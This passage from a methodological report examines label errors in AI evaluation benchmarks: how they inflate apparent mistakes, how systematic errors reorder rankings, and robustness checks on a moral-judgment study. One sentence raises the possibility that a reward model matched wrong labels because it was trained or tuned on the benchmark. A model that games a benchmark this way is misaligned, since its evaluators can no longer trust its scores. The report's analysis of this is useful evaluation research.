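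As a system becomes more accurate, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. For the system that is 95% accurate, they account for 9.5 of the 14 points it loses, or about two thirds. Similarly, in image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited benchmarks of difficult photographs and found that 42% to 48% of the mistakes by the five most accurate models were on images the audit had flagged as mislabelled. One of these benchmarks, ImageNet-Hard, had wrong labels on about 41% of its images. Selecting items that strong models get wrong also concentrates wrong labels, so a builder who keeps only the moral dilemmas that models get wrong may end up with many mislabelled ones.

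Random errors do less harm in training data, because they partly cancel out over many examples. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on a large amount of noisy model-written data outperformed the model that wrote it. Land and Bikel similarly argue that a disputed pair may be acceptable among thousands of training examples but is a poor test item, because the benchmark treats its label as the truth. Better labels still help somewhat. When Ferrao and colleagues replaced the original labels with the students' and trained the same safety classifier on the same prompts, its F1 score on other benchmarks rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

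### Random and systematic errors

Systematic errors can change which system looks best. If an overly strict labeller marks 100 acceptable acts as wrong in a 1,000-item benchmark, a system that judges every act correctly scores 90%, while one that makes only the same 100 errors scores 100%. A benchmark labelled by one model may therefore favour that model and related models, even if the overall rate of label error is low.

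Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the label on 78% of preference items whose labels were wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's items, or its developers may have tuned it to perform well on that kind of test, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which.

Correcting labels can change how models rank. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't in a picture, and found that the errors were unevenly split between the "yes" and "no" answers. On one part of the benchmark, the correction almost doubled the number of false alarms for most models, and some models with the best original scores dropped to the bottom.

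Whether label errors matter therefore depends on what a study uses the labels for. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis with human labels, as Zhang and colleagues did for Moral Composition Arena. Their main result concerns the close contrasts described earlier, in which all ten models rated profiles (people described by two acts) with one extreme virtue and a minor wrong above profiles with two minor virtues. The researchers measure preferences on the Elo scale from chess, where a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time.

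| Labels used to group the profiles | Lead of the profiles with an extreme virtue | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intensity labels | 35.0 points | 24.5 to 43.0 |
| The human median labels | 36.9 points | 27.3 to 43.8 |
| The model's labels, without profiles that use a disputed act | 40.6 points | 29.6 to 49.0 |

The lead was positive in all ten models each time, so the intensity errors didn't create the effect. They may have made it look slightly smaller, as random errors tend to do. But this was a weak test, because the two-act profiles use only 20 of the 229 acts, and the human median differed from the model's label on just two of those. The labels were also only used to group the profiles. The models never saw them, so changing the labels didn't change the models' preferences.

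The foundation labels are a greater risk. Zhang and colleagues report that all ten models rated sanctity acts lowest on average and that eight of the ten rated authority acts highest. These rankings depend on which acts count as sanctity or authority, and the annotators' majority disagreed with 31 of the 229 foundation labels. Many of the disputed labels don't seem to be random errors. If the epidemic volunteer belongs under care, for example, the sanctity average wrongly includes an act of great virtue. Regrouping the acts by the human foundation labels would show whether the rankings hold, without requiring new answers from the models.
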